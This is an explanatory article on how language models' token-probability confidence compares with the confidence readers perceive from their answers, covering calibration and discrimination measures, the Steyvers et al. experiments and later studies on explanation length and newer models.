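# The gap between a language model's internal confidence and the confidence its users perceive

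## What are internal confidence and perceived confidence, and how are they compared?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Every prediction comes with probabilities, and over many factual questions, high-probability answers tend to be correct more often than low-probability ones. Chatbot users rarely see these probabilities. They usually see an answer with an explanation around it, and have to decide from the wording how far to trust it.

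Internal confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Perceived confidence is the probability that a reader, seeing only the text, gives to that answer being correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared the two in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They found that readers' estimates matched how often the answers were right less closely than the models' probabilities did, and were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls the first shortfall the calibration gap and the second the discrimination gap.

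### Tokens and their probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rare one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature affects which token the software picks. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

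Since the text grows one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The first factor is the chance of the first token given the question alone; every later one also depends on the tokens already written.

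This product mixes the likelihood of a claim with the likelihood of one particular wording, so it doesn't directly measure the model's confidence in its answer. When asked for the first president of the United States, a model may split its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and various longer phrases. Each wording then gets a modest share, even if the model gives almost no probability to any other person. The usual remedy is to set up the question so that the answer is a single token.

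### Reading confidence from a letter

Internal confidence is easy to measure on a multiple-choice question. The prompt gives the question, lists the options under the letters A to D, and stops where the answer should come. The next token should be a letter, and the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters show its confidence in each option. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities in this format on a wide range of tests. They stress that the model has to see the options before it chooses, and they expect that single-token labels also help.

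Steyvers and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, using questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They retrieved the five most probable next tokens, kept the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.08, B 0.12, C 0.36 and D 0.04, and the remaining 0.40 goes to other tokens, the letters sum to 0.60 and the internal confidence in C is 0.36/0.60, or 0.60. The method fails if a letter is missing from the top five tokens. On the full set of 14,042 questions, they had to drop 8.7% of GPT-3.5's answers as incomplete.

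After rescaling, the chosen letter has the largest of four shares, so its share can never fall below 0.25, however little the model has to go on. The share also measures only how an option compares with the others listed. To test whether models could assess an option on its own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both dropped markedly. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), chose the new option too rarely, and including twenty worked examples in the prompt did not fix this. A share of 0.60 for C therefore means that C has 60% of the probability the model gives to the listed options. It is a good estimate of the chance that C is true only if one of those options must be true.

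### P(True)

Most questions that people type into a chatbot have no lettered options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a procedure called P(True), which converts any short answer into a multiple-choice question with two options. The model first answers the question. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, its own answer labeled as a "proposed answer", and the options (A) True and (B) False. The internal confidence is the probability the model puts on "True", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to one. If the model puts 0.27 on "True" and 0.63 on "False", P(True) is 0.27/0.90, or 0.30.

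How well P(True) works depends a lot on the prompt. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) in the Anthropic experiments was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples of such judgements helped, though it improved calibration more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It also helped to show the model five answers it had sampled for the same question, presented as "brainstormed ideas", before it assessed one of them. This benefit was greater for short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, than for computer code and written-out solutions to mathematical problems. Models were also worse at separating right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models, apparently in part because models tend to rate their own output as plausible.

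Steyvers and colleagues used P(True) for trivia questions that GPT-4o answered (the version listed as gpt-4o-mini in OpenAI's API). The median answer was two words long, and P(True) works best on such short answers. Even so, a statement such as "the model's internal confidence was 0.7" describes a measurement made with one prompt, and a different prompt could have produced a different number.

### What these readings are not

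A model can also state its confidence in its answer, by writing "I am 80% sure" or hedging with "I think". It generates these words as tokens like any others, so the "80%" need not match the probability it assigns to the letter C. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call stated confidence explicit and confidence from token probabilities implicit. In the studies they review, implicit confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than explicit confidence does. The results for calibration are less one-sided. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to work in which the stated numbers of instruction-tuned models (models with extra training to follow users' requests) were sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities.

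A model's stated confidence can be compared with its internal confidence or with its accuracy. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful calibration" for agreement between what a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. Ordinary calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 on a batch of answers and writes "I am 90% sure" each time, but only 60% of the answers are right, its statements are perfectly faithful but badly calibrated. Reporting internal confidence faithfully would therefore help users only as far as that confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

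Training can also change a model's internal confidence. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of response people rate highly, and found that their probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probability distributions, largely fixed the problem on three tests, so the training had distorted the information in the probabilities without destroying it. They warn that heavier training of this kind might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

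### Where internal confidence is hard to read

Internal confidence is hard to define for long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the product of those probabilities is about 0.37. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which gives 0.99 again, but neither number is the probability that the answer is right. Correctness is also hard to define, because a long answer may contain a dozen claims of which ten are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat how to define confidence and correctness for free-form text as open research questions. They mention methods that group sampled answers by meaning as a starting point.

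Reasoning models, which write a long stretch of intermediate text (a reasoning trace) before they answer, raise a different problem. The trace has often settled the answer before the model states it, so a high probability on the final letter may reflect little more than consistency with the preceding text. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. The researchers cut the traces of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into overlapping windows of 30 words and measured how close each window was in meaning to each possible answer. In the second-to-last window, options closer to the text were more likely to be correct. In the last window, this relation reversed for both models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The researchers attribute this to the end of a trace lying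 close to whichever answer the model is about to give, right or wrong. They measured similarity of meaning, not token probabilities, so the result is only suggestive about internal confidence. Liu and colleagues also report research in which long traces improved models' performance but made their self-assessment worse.

Researchers may also lack access to token probabilities. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues note that most commercial interfaces do not supply them. Some supply them only in certain modes. GPT-5.2 returns them only with its reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. Requesting them at any other reasoning setting produces an error, as does requesting them from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano. Researchers can instead use substitutes that need only text, either asking the model to state its confidence or putting the same question to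 it several times and counting how often the answers agree. Repeated sampling costs more with every run and gives coarse results, since four samples can measure agreement only in steps of a quarter. Both substitutes may be useful, but they measure the gap between perceived confidence and something other than the model's token probabilities. The lack of access is one reason why the experiment of Steyvers and colleagues, which used models as old as GPT-3.5, is hard to repeat in the same form on newer products.

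### Perceived confidence

Researchers can get a probability from a person more simply, by asking. Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's own confidence values. In one illustration of the procedure, the model's confidence in its answer is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95.

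The paper calls the reader's estimate "human confidence", but is ambiguous about what it measures. The formal definition is a person's assessment of how likely the answer is to be correct. Elsewhere, the paper describes the calibration gap as the difference between the model's internal confidence and "human perception of this confidence". These can differ, for example when a chatbot states flatly that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A reader who knows that the capital is Canberra would put the probability that the answer is correct near zero, but would still say the model seemed very sure. Participants in the experiment estimated only how likely the answer was to be correct.

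Their answers could therefore depend on what they already knew and on their general opinion of chatbots, as well as on how certain the text sounded. Steyvers and colleagues tried to limit the influence of prior knowledge. They expected the MMLU questions to be too hard for people without special training, and the results support this. Participants who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, after seeing the model's explanation, agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The influence of people's general opinion of chatbots is harder to exclude. A participant who gives 0.9 may be responding to assured prose, or may believe that computers are usually right about physics. Perceived confidence is thus a judgement about the answer, and only indirect evidence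 of how sure the reader thinks the model is.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

With a list of confidence values, from a model or from a person, and a record of which answers were correct, researchers can ask two separate things. One is calibration: whether answers held at 70% are right 70% of the time. The common score for it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the differences, with more weight for fuller bins:

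$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Zero is the best possible score. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size count equally.

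The other is discrimination: whether correct answers get more confidence than incorrect ones. The score is the area under the curve, AUC (some papers write AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With $N_{+}$ correct answers at confidence $C_i$ and $N_{-}$ incorrect answers at confidence $C_j$,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} \Bigl[ I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(C_i = C_j) \Bigr],$$

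where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The half point for ties matters, since people like round numbers and give the same one again and again. The formula as Steyvers and colleagues print it leaves the half point out. Taken literally, it would give 0 to a reader who rates every answer the same, although the paper itself puts chance performance at 0.5.

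Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct. Its internal confidence is 0.8 for five answers, four of which are correct, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are correct. One user, Ana, rates each answer at 0.9, and another, Ben, rates each at 0.6.

| | Confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.8 for five answers, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ana | 0.9 for all ten | 0.3 | 0.5 |
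| Ben | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 |

The model's ECE is zero because its accuracy equals its confidence in both bins, with four out of five correct at 0.8 and two out of five at 0.4. Its AUC is calculated by comparing each of the six correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10, and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Ana's single bin has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, so her ECE is 0.3. Her AUC is 0.5 because all her pairs are ties.

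Ben's case shows that good calibration does not imply discrimination. His calibration is perfect, but he has no idea which answers are wrong. His estimate could help him decide whether the chatbot is worth using at all, but not which answers to check.

Discrimination does not imply calibration either. Suppose Cleo gives 0.69 to each of the six correct answers and 0.61 to each of the four wrong ones. Her AUC is 1, since she ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but her confidence is far too low on the correct answers and far too high on the wrong ones. ECE can miss this, depending on the bins. If one bin runs from 0.6 to 0.7, her average confidence is 0.658 against an accuracy of 0.6, so her ECE is only 0.058. If that bin is split at 0.65, her ECE rises to 0.43. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity to bins among the main weaknesses of ECE. It also makes figures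 from different papers hard to compare, because Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while Steyvers and colleagues use bins of equal width. Within one study, where the same bins apply to models and readers, a difference in ECE is safer to interpret than either value alone.

### The two gaps

The calibration gap is the ECE of perceived confidence minus the ECE of internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUC of internal confidence minus the AUC of perceived confidence. Ana has a calibration gap of 0.3 and a discrimination gap of about 0.21. Ben has the same discrimination gap but a calibration gap of 0.

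Both gaps compare the model's confidence and the reader's confidence with the truth, and neither directly measures how far apart the two are. If a model assigned 0.9 to every answer and got 60% of them right, a reader who also gave 0.9 throughout would show no gap of either kind, although both would be badly overconfident. The calibration gap can also be zero when the two disagree, for example when the model is overconfident by 0.1 and the reader is underconfident by 0.1. The gaps are most informative when internal confidence tracks correctness fairly well, because only then does it contain useful information that could be missing from the text.

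Steyvers and colleagues computed AUC separately for each participant and averaged the results. For ECE, they pooled the whole group's ratings, because one person's forty ratings are too few to fill the bins. Their calibration figures therefore describe the group as a whole, and an individual reader could be much better or worse calibrated.

Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors to judge whether differences between conditions are more than chance. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed data are if there is a real difference than if there is none. They count values above 3 as moderate evidence of a difference and values above 10 as strong evidence. They count values below 1/3 as moderate evidence of no difference and values below 1/10 as strong evidence.

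## How large is the gap when people read a model's default explanation?

Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps in Experiment 1, where readers saw explanations that the models wrote without being told how sure to sound. The readers were far worse calibrated than the models on multiple-choice exam questions, but only slightly worse on trivia questions. On both, the readers were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities distinguished them fairly well.

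### Participants, questions and explanations

The researchers recruited 122 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Of these, 41 judged answers from GPT-3.5, 39 judged answers from PaLM 2, and 42 judged answers from GPT-4o-mini, which the paper's tables list as GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 groups got multiple-choice questions from MMLU and chose their own answer after each rating. The GPT-4o-mini group got questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and were told not to look anything up.

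To produce a default explanation, the researchers gave the model a new prompt containing the question and the model's own answer. They asked it to explain the answer and to repeat it in the explanation, and did not mention certainty. In one MMLU question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model must choose what they have in common just afterwards. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "velocity". Its explanation covers inelastic collisions and the conservation of momentum without hedging, and ends "Therefore, the correct answer is [A] Velocity." Chatbots often work out an answer and explain it in one reply. Here the model had to defend an answer already given in the prompt, which may have made the explanations more one-sided than ordinary replies.

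The choice of questions affects how to interpret the results. Steyvers and colleagues wanted to see how readers react when a model is unsure. A random sample would have contained few such cases, so they measured internal confidence on a large set of questions and then picked some from across its whole range. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they chose 350 questions per model from the full MMLU test set, 35 from each of ten subjects, spread as evenly as possible over four confidence bands between 0.2 and 1. The lowest band had fewer questions because the models rarely had so little confidence in their chosen answer. For GPT-4o-mini, they chose 336 questions from a set of 5,000 trivia questions, spread evenly over four bands between 0 and 1. They also balanced each participant's 40 questions across the bands.

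### The two gaps in numbers

| Model | Internal ECE | Perceived ECE | Calibration gap | Internal AUC | Perceived AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .160 | .751 | .589 | .162 |
| PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .137 | .746 | .602 | .144 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .141 | .165 | .024 | .781 | .593 | .188 |

With GPT-3.5, the readers' calibration error was about two and a half times the model's, and with PaLM 2 it was nearly double. With GPT-4o-mini the difference almost disappears, partly because readers did better and partly because the model's internal confidence was not especially well calibrated. The remaining difference of .024 may also be noise, since the paper gives confidence intervals across participants for AUC but not for the pooled ECE.

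The two similar ECE values for GPT-4o-mini also reflect different errors. Steyvers and colleagues measured overconfidence separately with the overconfidence error (OE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each excess by the confidence in that bin. It was .008 for GPT-4o-mini's internal confidence and .084 for its readers. The model was somewhat underconfident in its trivia answers, while at least half of the readers' error came from overconfidence. The near-zero calibration gap therefore does not show that readers had picked up the model's confidence from its text.

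The discrimination gap is large for all three models, and largest for GPT-4o-mini. Out of 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, a typical reader ranks about 59 correctly, while the models' probabilities rank about 75 to 78 correctly. The researchers computed AUC within each person's ratings, so differences between people, such as one rating everything at 90% and another at 60%, don't lower the readers' score.

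This gap probably doesn't come from the selection of questions, which could have given the models an artificially wide spread of confidence. On the full sets, internal confidence had an AUC of .78 for GPT-3.5, .73 for PaLM 2 and .85 for GPT-4o-mini, so the selection left two of the values almost unchanged and lowered the third. Nobody collected readers' ratings on the full sets, but the gap on the full trivia set could well be wider than .188.

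Even the models' AUC values are modest for practical purposes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds the answers it is least confident about. With an AUC of .71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. With an AUC of .85, it still has to withhold about 28%. A reader filtering answers at an AUC of .59 would have to discard even more correct ones.

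The perceived AUC for trivia was .593, between the values for the two sets of exam questions. It is a little surprising that readers did no better on trivia, since many people know some trivia and few could check the exam answers. But the trivia experiment used a different model, so it can't show how much prior knowledge helps in general.

At the end of the multiple-choice experiments, participants estimated how well they would score on similar questions in each of the ten subjects. Median estimates ranged from 30% in subjects such as high-school physics to 45% in subjects such as world history. The researchers then compared people who estimated above 50% in a subject with people who estimated below 50%. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was .600 in the more confident group and .579 in the other, and the ECE was .289 against .292. The Bayes factor for the difference in AUC was below 1, so the data did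 not support a real difference, and the PaLM 2 results were similar. People who thought they knew a subject were thus no better at judging the model's answers in it. The comparison is weak evidence about actual experts, since the researchers grouped people by their own estimates and recruited from the general public.

### Do people overestimate how accurate models are?

When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that people "generally overestimate the accuracy" of language models' output. That is true of Experiment 1, but the result depends on which questions the researchers used. They spread the questions evenly over the models' internal confidence, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 selected ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell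 from 63% to 55%, while PaLM 2's hardly changed, from 51% to 50%.

Suppose a reader, Dana, has formed the opinion that chatbots are right about three times in four, and rates every answer at 75%.

| Share of answers that are correct | Dana's error | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 points too high | .20 | .5 |
| 63% | 12 points too high | .12 | .5 |
| 75% | none | 0 | .5 |
| 85% | 10 points too low | .10 | .5 |
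| 99% | 24 points too low | .24 | .5 |

Dana behaves the same way in every row. A researcher would report that she trusts chatbots too much if 55% of the answers were correct, and too little if 99% were. Her AUC is always .5 because she rates all answers alike, and the proportion of correct answers doesn't affect AUC.

How far does this argument undercut the finding? The published scores allow a rough check. Let $O$ be the part of the readers' ECE that comes from bins where they were too confident, and $U$ the part from bins where they were not confident enough. Then ECE is $O + U$, and the readers' average rating exceeds the model's accuracy by $O - U$. The overconfidence error cannot be larger than $O$, because it multiplies each excess by a confidence of at most 1. It follows that

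$$2\,\mathrm{OE} - \mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \text{average rating} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}.$$

The average rating was between 18 and 26 points above accuracy for GPT-3.5 (perceived OE .220), between 17 and 29 points above for PaLM 2 (perceived OE .229), and between 0 and 17 points above for GPT-4o-mini.

If readers gave the same average ratings on the full question sets, they would still overestimate GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose accuracy is only 8 points and 1 point higher there. They would underestimate GPT-4o-mini by at least 5 points, because its accuracy is 22 points higher. Their average rating for it might rise on the full set, since they rated correct answers slightly higher, but with an AUC of .593 the rise would probably be small. Overestimation therefore looks like a solid result for the two older models on exam questions, but for GPT-4o-mini on trivia it may well be a product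 of the sampling.

Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident in their answers on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the stated confidence of eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In one test, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and states how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence and the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within twenty years, they averaged 81% and the true probability was 92%. According to Michael and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that difficulty affects accuracy more directly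 than it affects confidence. If confidence changes too little with difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Readers of chatbot answers may be even less responsive than that. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments where a model tried to persuade people over a series of trials. When participants did not learn the right answers, a model that had been wrong in the last four trials persuaded them as often as one that had been right in all four. The experiments measured persuasion, not probability ratings, but they make it more plausible that readers would trust answers to hard and easy questions about equally, as Dana does.

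### What carries over to the models of 2026?

A search in early December 2026 found no replication of Experiment 1 with newer models. The closest later study with human readers is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which people accepted or rejected a model's answers after seeing different kinds of explanation. These decisions can show how often people accept wrong answers, but a comparison with Experiment 1 would need probability ratings. It is therefore unknown, on the measures Steyvers and colleagues used, how well readers' confidence tracks the accuracy of current models. There is much more evidence about the models' side of the comparison.

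Researchers can still read internal confidence directly from models that anyone can download. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) did so for up to 20 models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using both of Steyvers and colleagues' measures. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were often as well calibrated as models without reasoning training, or better. P(True) also did badly, as many models gave values near 1 that had no meaningful relation to correctness. But Müller and colleagues applied it to long answers, averaging from 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset, so their result does not contradict P(True)'s success on GPT-4o-mini's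 two-word answers.

These findings complicate any attempt to repeat the measurement. If a model's probabilities are close to 1 for every answer, their AUC drops towards .5 and the discrimination gap shrinks, even though readers are no better at spotting errors. Other measures may still capture the model's uncertainty. In the same tests, Müller and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and found that agreement among them was well calibrated.

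The measured gap would also depend on how researchers read the probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared the token confidence of five open models with their stated confidence and found a difference of .304 in ECE. When they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before the point where they read its token probability, that difference shifted by .287, nearly its whole size. All the calibration gaps in Experiment 1 are smaller than this shift.

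Recent studies of the leading commercial models mostly report stated confidence, which is only a substitute for internal confidence. The results vary widely between models and tests. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses blindly among four options and always says 25% can expect a score of .1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with .103, but five of the 15 did worse than the blind guesser.

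*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on harder successors to the usual exam collections. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally more accurate, but all eight models tested were overconfident on average on questions that include images. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy on these questions by 10 points, and the worst model by almost 60. The timing of the estimate also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of .500 when it gave the estimate before solving the problem and .791 when it gave it afterwards.

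The most recent figures come from *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models in October 2026. The test used 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and 52 written case descriptions, mostly of rare diseases or conditions easily mistaken for them. Each case came with a list of up to 18 possible diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol wrote a probability for each option. GPT-6 Luna ran through an interface that returns a probability for each option directly, without producing text. This is probably the closest available measure of a current commercial model's internal confidence. The examination figures below are for the questions in Spanish.

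| Model and test | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, examination | 99.4% | 98.8% | .016 |
| GPT-6 Sol, cases | 76.9% | 81.4% | .074 |
| GPT-6 Luna, examination | 97.7% | 92.8% | .049 |
| GPT-6 Luna, cases | 63.5% | 70.3% | .113 |

Both models were slightly underconfident on the easy test and overconfident on the hard one, as the hard-easy effect predicts. On the cases, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of .872 for GPT-6 Sol and .876 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol gave 23 of its 52 diagnoses a probability of at least 90%, and all 23 were correct. These estimates are rough because there were few cases, and the models may have seen some of the material in training, since the examination questions and most of the case reports are public. In 18 further cases, the list did not contain the right diagnosis, and GPT-6 Sol never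 chose "None of the above" when Madrid-García and colleagues added it as an option.

If Dana read GPT-6 Sol's answers and still rated everything at 75%, she would be 24 points too low on the examination and within 2 points of the truth on the cases. The finding that people overestimate models is therefore a poor guide to how they would judge a current model, unless we know how hard the questions are. Weak discrimination is more likely than overestimation to have lasted, because a model's higher accuracy doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. If readers still had an AUC of about .6 on questions like the 52 cases, the discrimination gap would be around .27, wider than any of the three in Experiment 1. On the examination, GPT-6 Sol's answers differed from the answer key on only one of 172 questions, which is too few errors for a useful AUC, and a reader would have little chance of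 identifying that answer.

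## Do longer explanations make people more confident without making them better judges?

In Experiment 2 of Steyvers and colleagues, readers rated answers as more likely to be correct when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear whether they responded to the length itself or to the extra reasons a longer text usually contains, and the results of later studies are mixed.

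### Nine versions of each explanation

The experiment had 179 participants and used the same three models and sets of questions as Experiment 1. The researchers prepared nine versions of the explanation for each answer, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. They gave the model no instruction about length for the long versions and asked it to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The "uncertainty only" versions gave no reasons, just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

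The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 95 for GPT-4o-mini and 64 for PaLM 2. The short ones had 34, 24 and 24, and the versions without reasons had 9. No participant saw the same question twice. Every question appeared about equally often in each version, so easier questions can't explain why one length got higher ratings than another.

With the data from all three models combined, people gave higher confidence ratings after long explanations than after short ones (Bayes factor 25), and higher ratings after short explanations than after a statement of certainty with no reasons (Bayes factor above 100). The paper shows the size of these differences only in a chart. People did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor of .23 is moderate evidence that the two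 do not differ.

Both AUC values are lower than the .59 to .60 of Experiment 1, probably because of the certainty wording. The researchers assigned this wording regardless of the model's internal confidence, so wrong answers were as likely as right ones to come with "I am sure". Readers followed the wording, which changed their ratings for reasons unrelated to correctness and pulled AUC towards .5. This would also shrink any real difference in AUC between explanation lengths.

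The experiment is unlikely to have missed a large benefit of long explanations for discrimination, at least for readers like these, though long explanations could be somewhat worse than none. Each participant rated only about 13 answers at each length, too few for a precise individual score, but averaging over 179 people reduces the error. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the difference between the two averages at about .02.

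### What changed along with the length

The uncertainty-only version removes the reasons and most of the words. Comparing it with the short version tests whether people are more confident when they get any reason at all, not whether they prefer 115 words to 34.

The comparison between long and short explanations is closer to a test of length, but the content changed there too. In a question about colliding carts, GPT-3.5's long "sure" explanation used the carts' different masses to show that their kinetic energies and momenta must differ, which rules out the other options. The short "sure" explanation did not mention those options, and justified the answer by stating that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (total momentum is conserved). A reader who remembered some physics had a good reason to trust the long version more. The short "not sure" explanation expressed doubt about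 option A and then gave D as the correct answer. These examples all come from one question, but they show that the short explanations differed from the long ones in reasoning as well as length.

So it can be reasonable to become more confident after reading a longer explanation. But if the added reasons had been useful evidence, ratings should have risen more for right answers than for wrong ones, increasing AUC. Models can also produce plausible reasons for wrong answers, and most of these readers could not distinguish them from reasons for right answers.

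*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) later found a similar effect on decisions by comparing AI predictions with and without explanations. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, but it fits Experiment 2, where reasons made people trust the output more without making them more selective.

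### Length as a shortcut

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations shallowly and used simple cues such as length to guess whether the model was right. The idea comes from research on persuasion. According to psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic model, people often judge a message with very little thought, relying on features such as its length, the number of arguments in it, or how expert and likable its source seems.

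Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggested in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn the rule "length implies strength" if the strong messages they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed. Wood and colleagues cite an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo as support. Steyvers and colleagues also point to research on peer review that tests the effect of length more cleanly than Experiment 2. Readers in that research found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when they contained the same information as shorter ones.

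Most readers in Experiment 2 lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so the results do not show that they were careless. Someone who read every word, found each reason plausible and could not spot the mistake would also become more confident without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. To test whether readers were instead using length as a shortcut, researchers could lengthen some explanations with padding and others with real reasons. If padding raised confidence just as much, length itself would be the likely cause.

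A longer message can also make people suspicious. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a study in social psychology, reports that giving many arguments makes a communicator seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. If chatbot users react the same way, their confidence may stop rising, or even fall, once explanations reach a certain length.

### More evidence or just more words?

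In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses independently. A low-detail response had one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response had at least two of each. The tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic. The 304 participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They then read the AI's response and adjusted the slider.

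More detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale and made them more likely to change sides. The effect of detail did not clearly depend on tone. Tone also had an effect, with beliefs moving most after neutral responses (15.6 points on average), less after emphatic ones (13.2) and least after hedged ones (10.6). So detail can persuade people without any increase in expressed certainty. But the added detail consisted of facts and citations, which people have some reason to take seriously, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of word count.

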